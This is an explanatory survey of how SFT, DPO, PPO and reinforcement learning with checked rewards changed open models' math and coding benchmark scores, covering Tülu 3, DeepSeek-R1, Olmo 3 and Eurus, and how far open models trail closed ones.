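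Models trained on a judge's labels can still improve at coding. In *CodeUltraFeedback* (2024), language models graded programs for qualities such as style. After DPO on those grades, CodeLlama 7B Instruct scored well above its starting point on HumanEval, though SFT alone did slightly better. GPT-4 tended to give higher grades to programs that passed the tests, so its grades carried some information about correctness.

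### Which conditions separate gains from losses?

These studies used different models and problems, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of fresh samples. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied only how often the model wrote new solutions. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO on its own right and wrong answers to problems from NuminaMath, a public collection. They then tested it on 500 problems from MATH, with 50 attempts at each.

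| When the model wrote its solutions | Score on 500 MATH problems |
|---|---|
| No training | 47.4 |
| Once, before training | 53.7 |
| Every 100 updates | 58.9 |
| Every 10 updates | 57.2 |
| Every update | 58.7 |

Training on fresh samples scored about 5 points higher than training on stored ones, and refreshing the samples every 100 updates was enough. This is the best evidence for any of the conditions. As a model improves, its old mistakes become less typical of its output, and training on them teaches it less.

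A model can improve at math from preference pairs built from other models' solutions. Geng and colleagues got math gains using stored answers from two Qwen models, though the larger one was better at math than the model they were training. Such gains aren't guaranteed, since Eurus was also trained on stronger models' solutions and DPO lowered its score.

Keeping the correct answer's probability from falling matters when training would otherwise lower it. Adding a term that trains the model to imitate the correct answer made a large difference for Pang and colleagues. Lanchantin and colleagues saw no benefit from the same kind of term, but in their runs the chosen solutions had not become much less likely without it. In the Eurus runs, KTO and NCA kept the chosen answers' implicit rewards positive and avoided DPO's drop in performance without an added term.

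Step-level pairs have the weakest evidence of the three. They outperformed pairs of whole solutions by 0.8 to 1.6 points, and none of these studies tested whether that advantage remains when the model keeps writing new solutions.

The choice of prompts and labels had a larger effect than any of this. Lanchantin and colleagues also trained the same Llama model on requests that users had sent to ChatGPT, with a reward model choosing the better answer. They again used DPO with samples refreshed at every update, but the MATH score fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. When they mixed both kinds of training in one run, the MATH score rose to 57.3%, nearly as high as with math alone, and the score on Arena-Hard, a chat test, rose from 27.8 to 57.1. When they ran the two separately, the order mattered. Chat training after math training erased the whole math gain and lowered the MATH score to 33.3%.

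## What changes when the reward checks the answer?

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a learned reward model if a program can check the answers. The model being trained then earns a reward only when its final number matches the known result or its code passes the tests. With this method, DeepSeek turned an open base model into one that matched OpenAI's o1 on competition mathematics in January 2025. In Tülu 3, though, most of the math gains came from DPO, before training with checked rewards began.

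### Sample, check, reward, update

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They kept the PPO goal described earlier and replaced the reward model's score $r(x,y)$ with $v(x,y)$, which is 10 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Each training step has four parts:

1. The model writes one or more answers to a problem, sampling at random so that they differ.
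2. A program extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one, or runs the code against unit tests.
3. An answer that passes gets the full reward, and any other answer gets nothing.
4. The update makes answers that did better than expected more likely, and answers that did worse less likely.

PPO trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek uses, instead compares several answers to the same problem:

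$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

$R_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group of answers. The advantage, $A_i$, determines how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of that answer. Suppose the model writes 16 answers, and the 4 correct ones get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If only one answer were correct, its advantage would be 3.87.

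If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. When training the 7-billion-parameter version of their reasoning model, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (*Olmo 3*, 2025) therefore dropped problems that it already solved more than five times in eight. They also left out the division by the standard deviation, because it gives extra weight to problems that are very easy or very hard for the model.

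### How checkers and reward models go wrong

A reward model can score a polished wrong solution above a short correct one, and training then pushes the language model towards polish. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) saw a similar problem with a reward model for helpfulness, whose reward kept rising during training while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. They used no learned reward model for reasoning tasks and limited preference rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in their final training stage.

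Polished writing doesn't affect a checker's verdict, but checkers make other errors. They accept lucky guesses and programs that fail only on inputs the tests don't cover. They can also reject a correct answer in an unexpected format. Lambert and colleagues found that looking for the answer in three formats instead of one sometimes raised a model's measured MATH score by up to 10 points. Training with a stricter checker would have partly taught the model the expected format.

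The tests can be wrong too. For some of Olmo 3's coding problems, language models wrote both a solution and the tests. Ettinger and colleagues kept a problem if the solution passed more than 80% of its tests, and deleted the tests that the solution failed. If the solution contained a mistake, they could have deleted the tests that would have caught it.

Training with checked rewards still needs to be limited. When Lambert and colleagues weakened the KL penalty, the model moved further from its starting point and its average score over many benchmarks usually fell. Adding a reward model's score to the checked reward made the results noisier and lowered the GSM8K score.

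### Programming contests with PPO and DPO

Xu and colleagues, who proved that DPO has solutions PPO can't reach, also compared the two methods by training CodeLlama models on APPS, a collection of programming problems at three levels of difficulty. In PPO, a program earned a reward of 10 if it passed all the tests and 0 otherwise.

Xu and colleagues used the same tests to sort programs into pairs for DPO. The model wrote five programs for each problem, and if all five failed, they used a correct program from the dataset as the chosen answer. They repeated this with new samples, so they call the method iterative DPO. The scores are pass@5.

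| CodeLlama | Level | After SFT | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Introductory | 30.0 | 20.9 | 29.4 |
| 7B | Competition | 2.8 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 13B | Introductory | 33.7 | 33.0 | 36.4 |
| 13B | Competition | 3.6 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| 34B | Introductory | 38.6 | 34.2 | 44.4 |
| 34B | Competition | 3.9 | 3.7 | 9.1 |

PPO didn't help the smallest model, but it more than doubled the largest model's score on competition problems. Iterative DPO raised none of these scores.

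The second dataset, CodeContests, is harder. The model writes 1,000 programs per problem, runs them on the example tests in the problem statement and submits 10 for the hidden tests. Under this measure, called 10@1k, a problem counts as solved if one of the 10 passes.

| Model | 10@1k on the CodeContests test set |
|---|---|
| CodeLlama 34B after SFT | 15.2 |
| DPO | 0.0 |
| Iterative DPO | 3.2 |
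| PPO | 22.4 |
| AlphaCode 41B | 16.4 |

AlphaCode is DeepMind's system for programming contests. The test set has 165 problems, so PPO's lead over AlphaCode is about 10 problems, which is at the edge of the margin of error. On the validation problems, AlphaCode scored slightly higher, with 21.0% to PPO's 19.7%. PPO's gain of 7.2 points over the SFT model is a little more reliable.

Xu and colleagues trained a model with plain DPO on correct and incorrect programs that came with the dataset. After one pass over these pairs, the model wrote meaningless fragments of code and solved no problems. Mislabeled pairs can't easily explain this, since tests had determined which programs were correct. But the loss had no term to keep the correct program likely, and Pang and colleagues found that such a term made a large difference in math. The collapse may therefore be a failure of that loss rather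 than of preference pairs in general.

PPO also needed the right settings. With batches of 64, it cut the 34-billion-parameter model's introductory score from 38.6% to 18.0%, even though the reward was just as accurate. Normalizing the advantages brought the score back to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and slowly updating the reference model raised it to 44.4%.

### Tülu 3, stage by stage

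Tülu 3 trains Meta's Llama 3.1 base models with SFT, then DPO, then PPO with verifiable rewards. The last stage used the training problems of GSM8K and MATH, about 7,500 from each, and about 15,000 instructions with checkable constraints, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. It included no coding problems.

| Model (scores from 2024) | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval, pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | 76.2 | 31.5 | 86.2 |
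| After DPO | 84.3 | 42.0 | 83.9 |
| After verifiable rewards | 87.6 | 43.7 | 83.9 |
| Tülu 3 70B after SFT | 91.1 | 53.7 | 92.9 |
| After DPO | 93.5 | 62.3 | 92.4 |
| After verifiable rewards | 93.5 | 63.0 | 92.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024) | 74.3 | 41.2 | 87.1 |
| GPT-4o mini (July 2024) | 83.0 | 67.9 | 90.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (October 2024) | 90.1 | 68.0 | 90.8 |

At 8 billion parameters, DPO added 8.1 points on GSM8K and verifiable rewards added another 3.3. On MATH, the two stages added 10.5 and 1.7 points. At 70 billion parameters, verifiable rewards didn't change the GSM8K score and added 0.7 points on MATH, which is within the margin of error. HumanEval scores didn't clearly change after either stage.

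Even the gains at 8 billion parameters may overstate how much mathematics the model learned from rewards based on checked answers. Lambert and colleagues trained it on problems from the same collections as the tests, with the same standard worked examples and the same kind of answer extraction. They also chose the final checkpoint by its scores on MATH and on an instruction-following test. Some runs reached 89.4% on GSM8K but did worse on other tests.

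Larger models can benefit from verifiable rewards, despite the small gain at 70 billion parameters. Lambert and colleagues used a lower learning rate for that model, and it changed little during training. Verifiable rewards raised a later 405-billion-parameter version's MATH score by 7.4 points, from 59.9% to 67.3%. DPO had lowered that version's score by 3.5 points, so about half of the gain made up for that loss.

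The final 8-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3.5 Turbo by 13.3 points on GSM8K and 2.5 on MATH, and matched it on HumanEval within the margin of error. In 2023, much larger open models were trying to match GPT-3.5 Turbo. The 70-billion-parameter model beat Claude 3.5 Haiku on GSM8K but trailed it by 5 points on MATH. GPT-4o mini's GSM8K score may be too low, because Lambert and colleagues had serious formatting errors with closed models on some other tests.

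### DeepSeek-R1, with no DPO stage

DeepSeek applied checked rewards on a much larger scale. Its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. Guo and colleagues first trained this model with GRPO, skipping SFT and preference tuning. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to putting the reasoning and the answer between the required markers.

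The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, an American high-school competition that is much harder than most of MATH. Its answers grew longer during training, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common as the model checked its steps more often in writing.

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek built R1 in several further stages. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), the second round of SFT started again from the base model rather than continuing from the model that had just gone through reinforcement learning.

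| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Base model, then checked rewards | 77.9 | 50.0 | 1444 | 24.7 |
| Dev1 | Base model, then SFT on thousands of examples | 59.0 | 57.5 | 1534 | 50.1 |
| Dev2 | Dev1, then checked rewards | 74.0 | 63.5 | 1687 | 55.8 |
| Dev3 | Base model, then SFT on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 64.6 | 1746 | 62.1 |
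| R1 | Dev3, then checked rewards and reward models | 79.8 | 65.9 | 2029 | 87.6 |

The step from Dev1 to Dev2 shows most clearly what checked rewards added after SFT. AIME rose by 15 points and LiveCodeBench by 6. In the last stage, which also used preference rewards, AIME hardly changed and AlpacaEval 2 rose by 25.5 points. The Codeforces rating rose by a substantial 283 points in that stage, although Guo and colleagues describe the stage's math and coding gains as marginal.

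Dev3 shows that SFT can pass on skills learned through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek sampled solutions to reasoning problems from the earlier reinforcement learning model and kept only the correct ones, which gave it about 600,000 examples. It then trained the base model on these and about 200,000 other examples. The resulting model scored 78.1% on AIME with no reinforcement learning of its own.

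R1 was level with the December 2024 version of o1, OpenAI's closed reasoning model, on AIME (79.8% against 79.2%) and MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH (97.3% against 96.4%). GPT-4o, which doesn't write out long reasoning before it answers, scored 9.3% on AIME and 74.6% on MATH-500. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so differences of a few points between models mean little, but the 70-point gap between R1 and GPT-4o is meaningful.

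Leaked test questions are unlikely to explain R1's results. DeepSeek removed about 6 million texts from the pretraining data because they overlapped with math tests, though reworded copies could have remained. The 2024 Chinese high-school olympiad is a better check because it took place after the pretraining data ended. R1 scored 78.8% on it, compared with 10.8% for GPT-4o.

R1 improved less at software engineering, where running the tests takes much longer and DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning. On SWE-bench Verified, which measures how well a model fixes real bugs in existing software, R1 scored 49.2%, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary assistant built from the same base model.

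### Olmo 3, with and without DPO

DeepSeek didn't use DPO to train R1, so comparing R1's stages can't separate the effects of DPO and reinforcement learning. The Allen Institute for AI used both to train Olmo 3, a fully open model family. The Think models write long reasoning before they answer, and the Instruct models answer more directly. Each cell of the table lists the scores after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, in that order. The 32B columns use the updated 3.1 release.

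| Test (scores from 2025) | Think 7B | Think 32B | Instruct 7B | Instruct 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 → 62.7 → 64.6 | 66.2 → 70.7 → 78.1 | 7.2 → 20.4 → 32.5 | 8.2 → 23.3 → 57.9 |
| MATH | 94.4 → 92.4 → 95.1 | 95.6 → 95.9 → 96.2 | 65.1 → 79.6 → 87.3 | 74.4 → 86.6 → 93.4 |
| HumanEval+ | 88.2 → 91.4 → 89.9 | 90.0 → 91.6 → 91.5 | 69.8 → 72.9 → 77.2 | 80.8 → 85.7 → 86.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 → 75.1 → 75.2 | 75.8 → 81.9 → 83.3 | 20.0 → 18.8 → 29.5 | 35.4 → 49.6 → 54.7 |

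DPO produced most of the coding gain in the Think models. In the Instruct models, both DPO and reinforcement learning helped, and reinforcement learning more than doubled the 32-billion-parameter model's AIME score.

Running DPO before reinforcement learning could hide part of what reinforcement learning can do, because DPO might already have produced the easy gains. Ettinger and colleagues therefore also ran reinforcement learning on the 7-billion-parameter Think model directly after SFT. The last column is a plain average of the other four.

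| Think 7B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 69.6 | 57.6 | 88.2 | 67.8 | 70.8 |
| SFT, then DPO | 74.6 | 62.7 | 91.4 | 75.1 | 76.0 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 70.0 | 62.4 | 87.9 | 70.7 | 72.8 |
| SFT, DPO, then reinforcement learning | 73.2 | 64.2 | 89.9 | 73.4 | 75.2 |

On these tests, DPO alone raised the average score by 5.2 points and reinforcement learning alone raised it by 2.0. Reinforcement learning after DPO added nothing to the average, but it helped elsewhere, for example raising an instruction-following score from 75.9% to 82.3%.

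These are single runs of 1,000 steps, and longer training can change the results. When Ettinger and colleagues extended the 32-billion-parameter Think model's run from 750 to 2,300 steps, its AIME 2025 score rose from 72.5% to 78.1%, while its LiveCodeBench score stayed the same. They stopped because they ran out of compute, before the scores had fully leveled off.

DPO here also differed greatly from the chat tuning of 2023. For the Think models, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answers and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones, following the approach of Geng and colleagues. When Ettinger and colleagues ran DPO on these pairs, a development model's LiveCodeBench score rose from 67.0% to 72.6%. Imitation can't explain the gain, because SFT on the chosen answers alone lowered the score from 67.0% to 55.1%.

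The reinforcement learning also used some non-verifiable rewards. About a fifth of the Think models' roughly 105,000 prompts were general chat, and another language model graded the answers to them.

### How far behind are open models in 2026?

GSM8K and HumanEval no longer separate the leading models. In the Tülu 3 tests, the 405-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o all scored between 91% and 96% on GSM8K and between 94% and 97% on HumanEval at pass@10. Ettinger and colleagues dropped saturated tests for Olmo 3, and their final set does not include GSM8K. MATH also leaves little room for improvement, since an open model with 32 billion parameters scores 96.2%.

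By early 2026, open and closed models had similar scores on harder coding tests. *AI Models • Open Source vs Frontier* (2026) lists SWE-bench Verified scores from February. Two closed Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 (80.9%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (80.8%), scored higher than three open-weight Chinese models, MiniMax M2.5 (80.2%), GLM-5 (77.8%) and Kimi K2.5 (76.8%). The test has 500 tasks, so MiniMax M2.5 was only three or four tasks behind Claude Opus 4.5.

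Another measure of the gap is how long ago a closed model first reached the level of today's best open one. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index. On that index, the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months.

An open model can be only a few months behind closed models and still have a sizable gap in score to the best one. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), which uses a different index, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026. That matched GPT-5.4, a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

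The lag is longer on some newer or less common tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about 7 months in September 2026 on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, and 6 to 7 months in October on cybersecurity skills.

*How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind closed models on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. This may be because developers of open models trained more heavily on data that resembles the public tests, though the private tests could also measure different skills. The gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025.

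Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that R1 wasn't useful for everyday programming despite its high test scores, and that no one used it for economically valuable work. By August 2026, they judged that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks companies had been paying Anthropic to do.

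## How much of the deficit came from pretraining?

Pretraining accounts for most of the coding deficit in models built on Llama 2. It accounts for less of the math deficit, because SFT on worked solutions could close much of it. Preference tuning mattered less than pretraining or SFT. Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the exact shares, because OpenAI has not published the weights or training data of the base models behind GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The best evidence comes from experiments that change one stage of training and keep the others the same.

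### GPT-4 before and after RLHF

OpenAI gave GPT-4 the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the base model averaged 73.7% and the tuned model 74.0%. Scores on the math exams moved in both directions:

| Exam | Questions | Base model | After RLHF | Change in correct answers |
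|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT Math | 58 | 91.4 | 86.2 | −3 |
| GRE Quantitative | 40 | 57.5 | 67.5 | +4 |
| AP Calculus BC | 45 | 66.7 | 57.8 | −4 |
| AP Statistics | 40 | 60.0 | 62.5 | +1 |
| AMC 10 | 25 | 28.0 | 24.0 | −1 |
| AMC 12 | 25 | 20.0 | 32.0 | +3 |

Both versions answered 142 of the 233 questions correctly, so the gains and losses cancel out. But 233 questions are too few to rule out that RLHF raised or lowered math skill by up to about 6 points.

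The format also helped the base model, because each prompt contained solved problems with explanations, so the model could pick up the task without training in following instructions. OpenAI left out the free-response questions because the tuned model would have had an unfair advantage on them. The comparison included no programming.

OpenAI used the base model to get GPT-4's scores of 92.0% on GSM8K and 67.0% on HumanEval, though Fu and colleagues list them as scores after RLHF. The Llama 2 70B base model scored 55.5% on GSM8K and 29.9% on HumanEval, so it was about 37 points behind on both tests before any assistant training.

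RLHF may have improved coding more than the exams suggest. *DeepSeek-Coder* reports a HumanEval score of 84.1% for the tuned GPT-4, 17 points above the base model. But the prompt and the version of GPT-4 may both have changed between the two tests.

### From code-davinci-002 to GPT-3.5

OpenAI once offered the earlier stages of GPT-3.5 to developers as separate models. In *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023), Ye, Chen and colleagues trace the series from code-davinci-002, whose training data included billions of lines of code. SFT turned it into text-davinci-002, and PPO turned that into text-davinci-003. GPT-3.5 Turbo is a later version for chat. Fu and colleagues collected these scores:

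| Model | Training added | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | none | 66.6 | 73.7 | 64.5 | 47.0 |
| text-davinci-002 | SFT | 55.4 | 67.2 | 60.0 | not reported |
| text-davinci-003 | PPO | not reported | 70.7 | 64.6 | not reported |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | chat tuning | 74.9 | 70.1 | 67.3 | 48.1 |
| LLaMA 65B (base) | none | 50.9 | not reported | 63.4 | 23.7 |

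The GSM8K score fell by 11.2 points after SFT, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 8.3 points above the base model. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance, but Fu and colleagues took some of the scores from other publications, which may have used different prompts.

This table supports only a tentative division of the deficit. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 Turbo led LLaMA 65B by 24.0 points and code-davinci-002 led LLaMA 65B by 15.7, which suggests that about two-thirds of the gap existed before assistant training. On HumanEval, the gap between the base models was 23.3 points. That is 95% of the total gap if GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 48.1%, the figure OpenAI published for GPT-3.5, but only 48% if it scored 72.2%, the figure Wang and colleagues measured for ChatGPT.

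Ye and colleagues tested the series on 21 datasets of language understanding, none of them about math or code. With three examples in the prompt, code-davinci-002 judged opinions in laptop reviews correctly 97.0% of the time, compared with 85.4% for text-davinci-002 and 90.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. They concluded that RLHF made answers more human-like but didn't directly improve performance, and that alignment training made the models worse at some tasks. However, they tested code-davinci-002 on only 100 examples per dataset.

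They also suspect that GPT-3.5 Turbo is a smaller model than text-davinci-003. If so, GPT-3.5 Turbo differs from code-davinci-002 in more than tuning, and the difference between their scores doesn't measure what tuning added.

### Could better tuning have closed the gap?

In May 2023, two research groups answered this question differently. Fu and colleagues were hopeful about tuning LLaMA 65B, partly because all of the six strongest models on their list except Google's PaLM 2 had been through RLHF. They also recommended working on better base models.

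The closest test of their forecast is Llama 2 70B, which Meta pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, compared with 1.4 trillion for LLaMA 65B. Ivison and colleagues found that, after SFT and DPO, it nearly matched the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 on MMLU (67.8% against 67.9%) and BIG-Bench Hard (66.0% against 66.1%). It scored lower on GSM8K, but the difference was inconclusive, so it was clearly behind only in coding.

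The forecast was about right for knowledge and reasoning but wrong for coding, even with a somewhat better base model. The GSM8K gain came from SFT, not DPO. More specialized preference tuning could do better, as Pang and colleagues later showed with Llama 2 Chat 70B.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) argued that groups developing open models should concentrate on better base models. They trained GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA (1.5 to 13 billion parameters) to imitate ChatGPT's answers. Their training sets ranged from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens and came mostly from conversations users had posted online.

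About 70 crowd workers compared the imitation models' answers to 255 new prompts with ChatGPT's, and rated roughly 70% of them as equal or better. The prompts included no coding, because crowd workers couldn't judge it reliably. On the automatic tests, which covered general knowledge and HumanEval, more imitation data brought little or no improvement, while larger base models did better.

They give exact scores for Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge:

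| Model | Before training | After broad imitation of ChatGPT | After 6,000 examples resembling the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | | |

Broad imitation of ChatGPT made both models worse, but training on targeted examples closed 7 points of the larger model's 11-point gap with ChatGPT. The broadly trained models had mainly copied ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA did so 13% of the time before training and 81% of the time after training on 150 million tokens. A second ChatGPT answer did so 83% of the time.

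Gudibande and colleagues tested only SFT, and they acknowledge that RLHF might have improved the results further. They also used model size as a stand-in for base model quality. Still, their distinction between broad and targeted data fits the Tülu 2 results. When Ivison and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B only on shared chat conversations, its GSM8K score rose from 12.0% to 20.0% and its HumanEval score from 26.8% to 29.2%. The full Tülu 2 mixture, which adds worked reasoning and code, raised the scores to 34.0% and 36.9%.

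### Replacing the base model

Ivison and colleagues compared DPO and PPO in 2024. They reported scores for nearly every stage of training, then repeated the process with a newer base model. The PPO runs in the table used the 70-billion-parameter reward model.

| Model | Reasoning | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, base | 37.0 | 30.7 |
| After SFT | 47.8 | 45.1 |
| After SFT and DPO | 50.9 | 45.9 |
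| After SFT and PPO | 53.9 | 47.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, after the same SFT | 58.6 | 56.4 |
| After SFT and DPO | 56.2 | 55.6 |
| After SFT and PPO | 60.8 | 55.0 |

SFT raised Llama 2 13B's scores by 10.8 points in reasoning and 14.4 in coding. The PPO run with the best reasoning score then added 6.1 points in reasoning and 2.2 in coding. With Llama 3 8B as the base model, the same SFT data and no preference tuning, scores were 10.8 points higher in reasoning and 11.3 higher in coding than Llama 2's after SFT. The better base model therefore improved both skills more than preference tuning did, and its gain in coding was about five times as large. Llama 3 8B has fewer parameters, so size can't explain its advantage.

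Nearly all the improvement in the reasoning average came from grade-school math, which Llama 2 13B had practiced during SFT. Its GSM8K score rose from 25.0% to 46.0% after SFT and to 58.0% after PPO. Its BIG-Bench Hard score rose only from 48.9% to 49.5% after SFT and to 49.8% after PPO.

Part of the coding gain from SFT may come from the prompt, since Ivison and colleagues gave tuned models extra instructions on HumanEval+. They report no scores for Llama 3 8B before SFT, so its lead could have existed already, or the model could have learned more from the same examples. Either would be an effect of pretraining, but only in the first case would better pretraining have improved the scores without SFT.

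### Larger models and more code

Tülu 2 allows another comparison because Ivison and colleagues tuned three sizes of Llama 2 on the same data. Each cell lists the scores of the base, SFT and DPO models.

| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 12.0 → 34.0 → 34.5 | 25.0 → 46.0 → 49.5 | 55.5 → 73.0 → 71.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 39.3 → 48.5 → 45.5 | 48.9 → 49.5 → 49.4 | 66.0 → 68.4 → 66.0 |
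| HumanEval, pass@10 | 26.8 → 36.9 → 40.0 | 32.5 → 49.0 → 48.9 | 60.1 → 68.5 → 68.9 |

The untuned 70-billion-parameter model beat the fully tuned 13-billion-parameter one on all three tests. SFT helped at every size, but the quality of the SFT data mattered less for larger models. Compared with the original Tülu data, the Tülu 2 mixture improved the average over eight tests by 13% at 7 billion parameters and by 1% at 70 billion.

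Model size affects both capacity and the amount of pretraining computation. Comparing Llama 2 with Code Llama allows a look at pretraining data alone, because Meta made Code Llama by continuing to pretrain Llama 2 on code. Ivison and colleagues gave both families the same SFT.

| Model | HumanEval, base | HumanEval, after SFT | GSM8K, base | GSM8K, after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 26.8 | 36.9 | 12.0 | 34.0 |
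| Code Llama 7B | 58.7 | 68.9 | 12.0 | 33.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 32.5 | 49.0 | 25.0 | 46.0 |
| Code Llama 13B | 69.8 | 76.2 | 22.0 | 41.0 |
| Code Llama 34B | 77.6 | 82.5 | 35.0 | 54.0 |

At 7 billion parameters, extra pretraining on code raised the HumanEval score by 32 points, and SFT left that lead unchanged. At 13 billion, the lead was 37 points before SFT and 27 afterwards. SFT added 5 to 17 points, and DPO never added more than about 3. The tuned 34-billion-parameter Code Llama came within 5.5 points of the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, a difference near the margin of error, while Tülu 2+DPO, which was twice as large, was 19 points behind GPT-3.5. This comparison is the strongest evidence that pretraining caused most of the coding deficit.

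Fu and colleagues guessed that LLaMA 65B trailed code-davinci-002 in math because it lacked training on code. The GSM8K scores count against this explanation, since training on additional code did not improve them at either model size. The small drops at 13 billion parameters are within the margin of error for 200 questions. A very large model might still benefit, but these results suggest that the math and coding deficits had different causes.

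### The same base model with different SFT data

The Eurus results suggest that pretraining was less decisive. Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on several versions of their SFT data and averaged the scores for each skill.

| SFT data | Math | Coding | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning data plus three general datasets | 58.5 | 44.9 | 64.6 |
| The same, but with the source datasets' own solutions | 46.1 | 33.9 | 64.4 |
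| Three general datasets only | 33.5 | 31.2 | 65.3 |

Removing the reasoning data lowered the math average by 25.0 points and the coding average by 13.7, while the base model stayed the same. These losses are larger than the gains from replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3, although the tests differ. (Eurus 7B's five math scores in the main results average 54.2, not 58.5, so this experiment seems to use a slightly different set of math tests.)

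About half of the math effect comes from how the solutions were written. Yuan and colleagues' solutions break a problem into steps and often use short programs. OpenAI's models wrote many of these solutions, so the SFT data could have passed on some of the closed assistants' skill. The experiment therefore doesn't show that Mistral 7B had all of this ability after pretraining.

Tuned versions of the 70-billion-parameter Code Llama differ just as widely. Yuan and colleagues tested four of them:

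| Model built on Code Llama 70B | HumanEval, pass@1 | LeetCode | MATH | GSM-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Instruct version | 56.7 | 14.4 | 12.0 | 34.9 |
| OpenCodeInterpreter | 77.4 | 20.0 | 29.2 | 46.1 |
| OpenMath | 39.0 | 15.0 | 45.9 | 62.2 |
| Eurus after SFT | 75.6 | 33.3 | 40.6 | 58.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, for comparison | 76.8 | 23.3 | 37.8 | 61.2 |

OpenMath and Eurus show that tuning could remove the 26-point deficit on MATH seen in Meta's version, at least when models are allowed to write programs to solve the problems. Someone who had tested only Meta's version might have blamed the base model for that deficit.

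Zephyr's low scores, too, clearly reflect both its tuning data and its base model. After DPO training on chat preferences, it scored 5.0% on MATH. Eurus 7B, which has the same base model, scored 32.6% after SFT, closing 27.6 of the 32.8 points that separated Zephyr from GPT-3.5 Turbo. On HumanEval, Eurus closed 26.2 of 47.5 points. Eurus did have the advantage of training on MATH's training problems.

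### Does reinforcement learning add new ability?

SFT on another model's solutions can teach a model something new, but it is less clear whether reinforcement learning can. If reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at problems it already solves occasionally, the base model limits what this training can achieve.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning ability by giving models many attempts at each problem. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and after training it solves one 60% of the time and never solves the other. Its average success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) rises from 2% to 30%. But with 128 attempts, the base model has a 92% chance of solving each problem, while the trained model's pass@128 is about 50% because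 it almost always solves the first problem and never solves the second.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern when they compared Llama 3.1 8B and several Qwen 2.5 base models with versions trained on checked math answers, using the same prompt for both. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a math and science benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. They also report a similar reversal in code, where lucky guesses rarely pass all the unit tests.

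A model could guess a math answer in that many attempts, so they read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems. The base model solved 25 problems at least once but less than 5% of the time, and 24 of them had at least one solution with valid reasoning. For the trained model, it was 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had valid reasoning for five of six such problems, excluding one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six.

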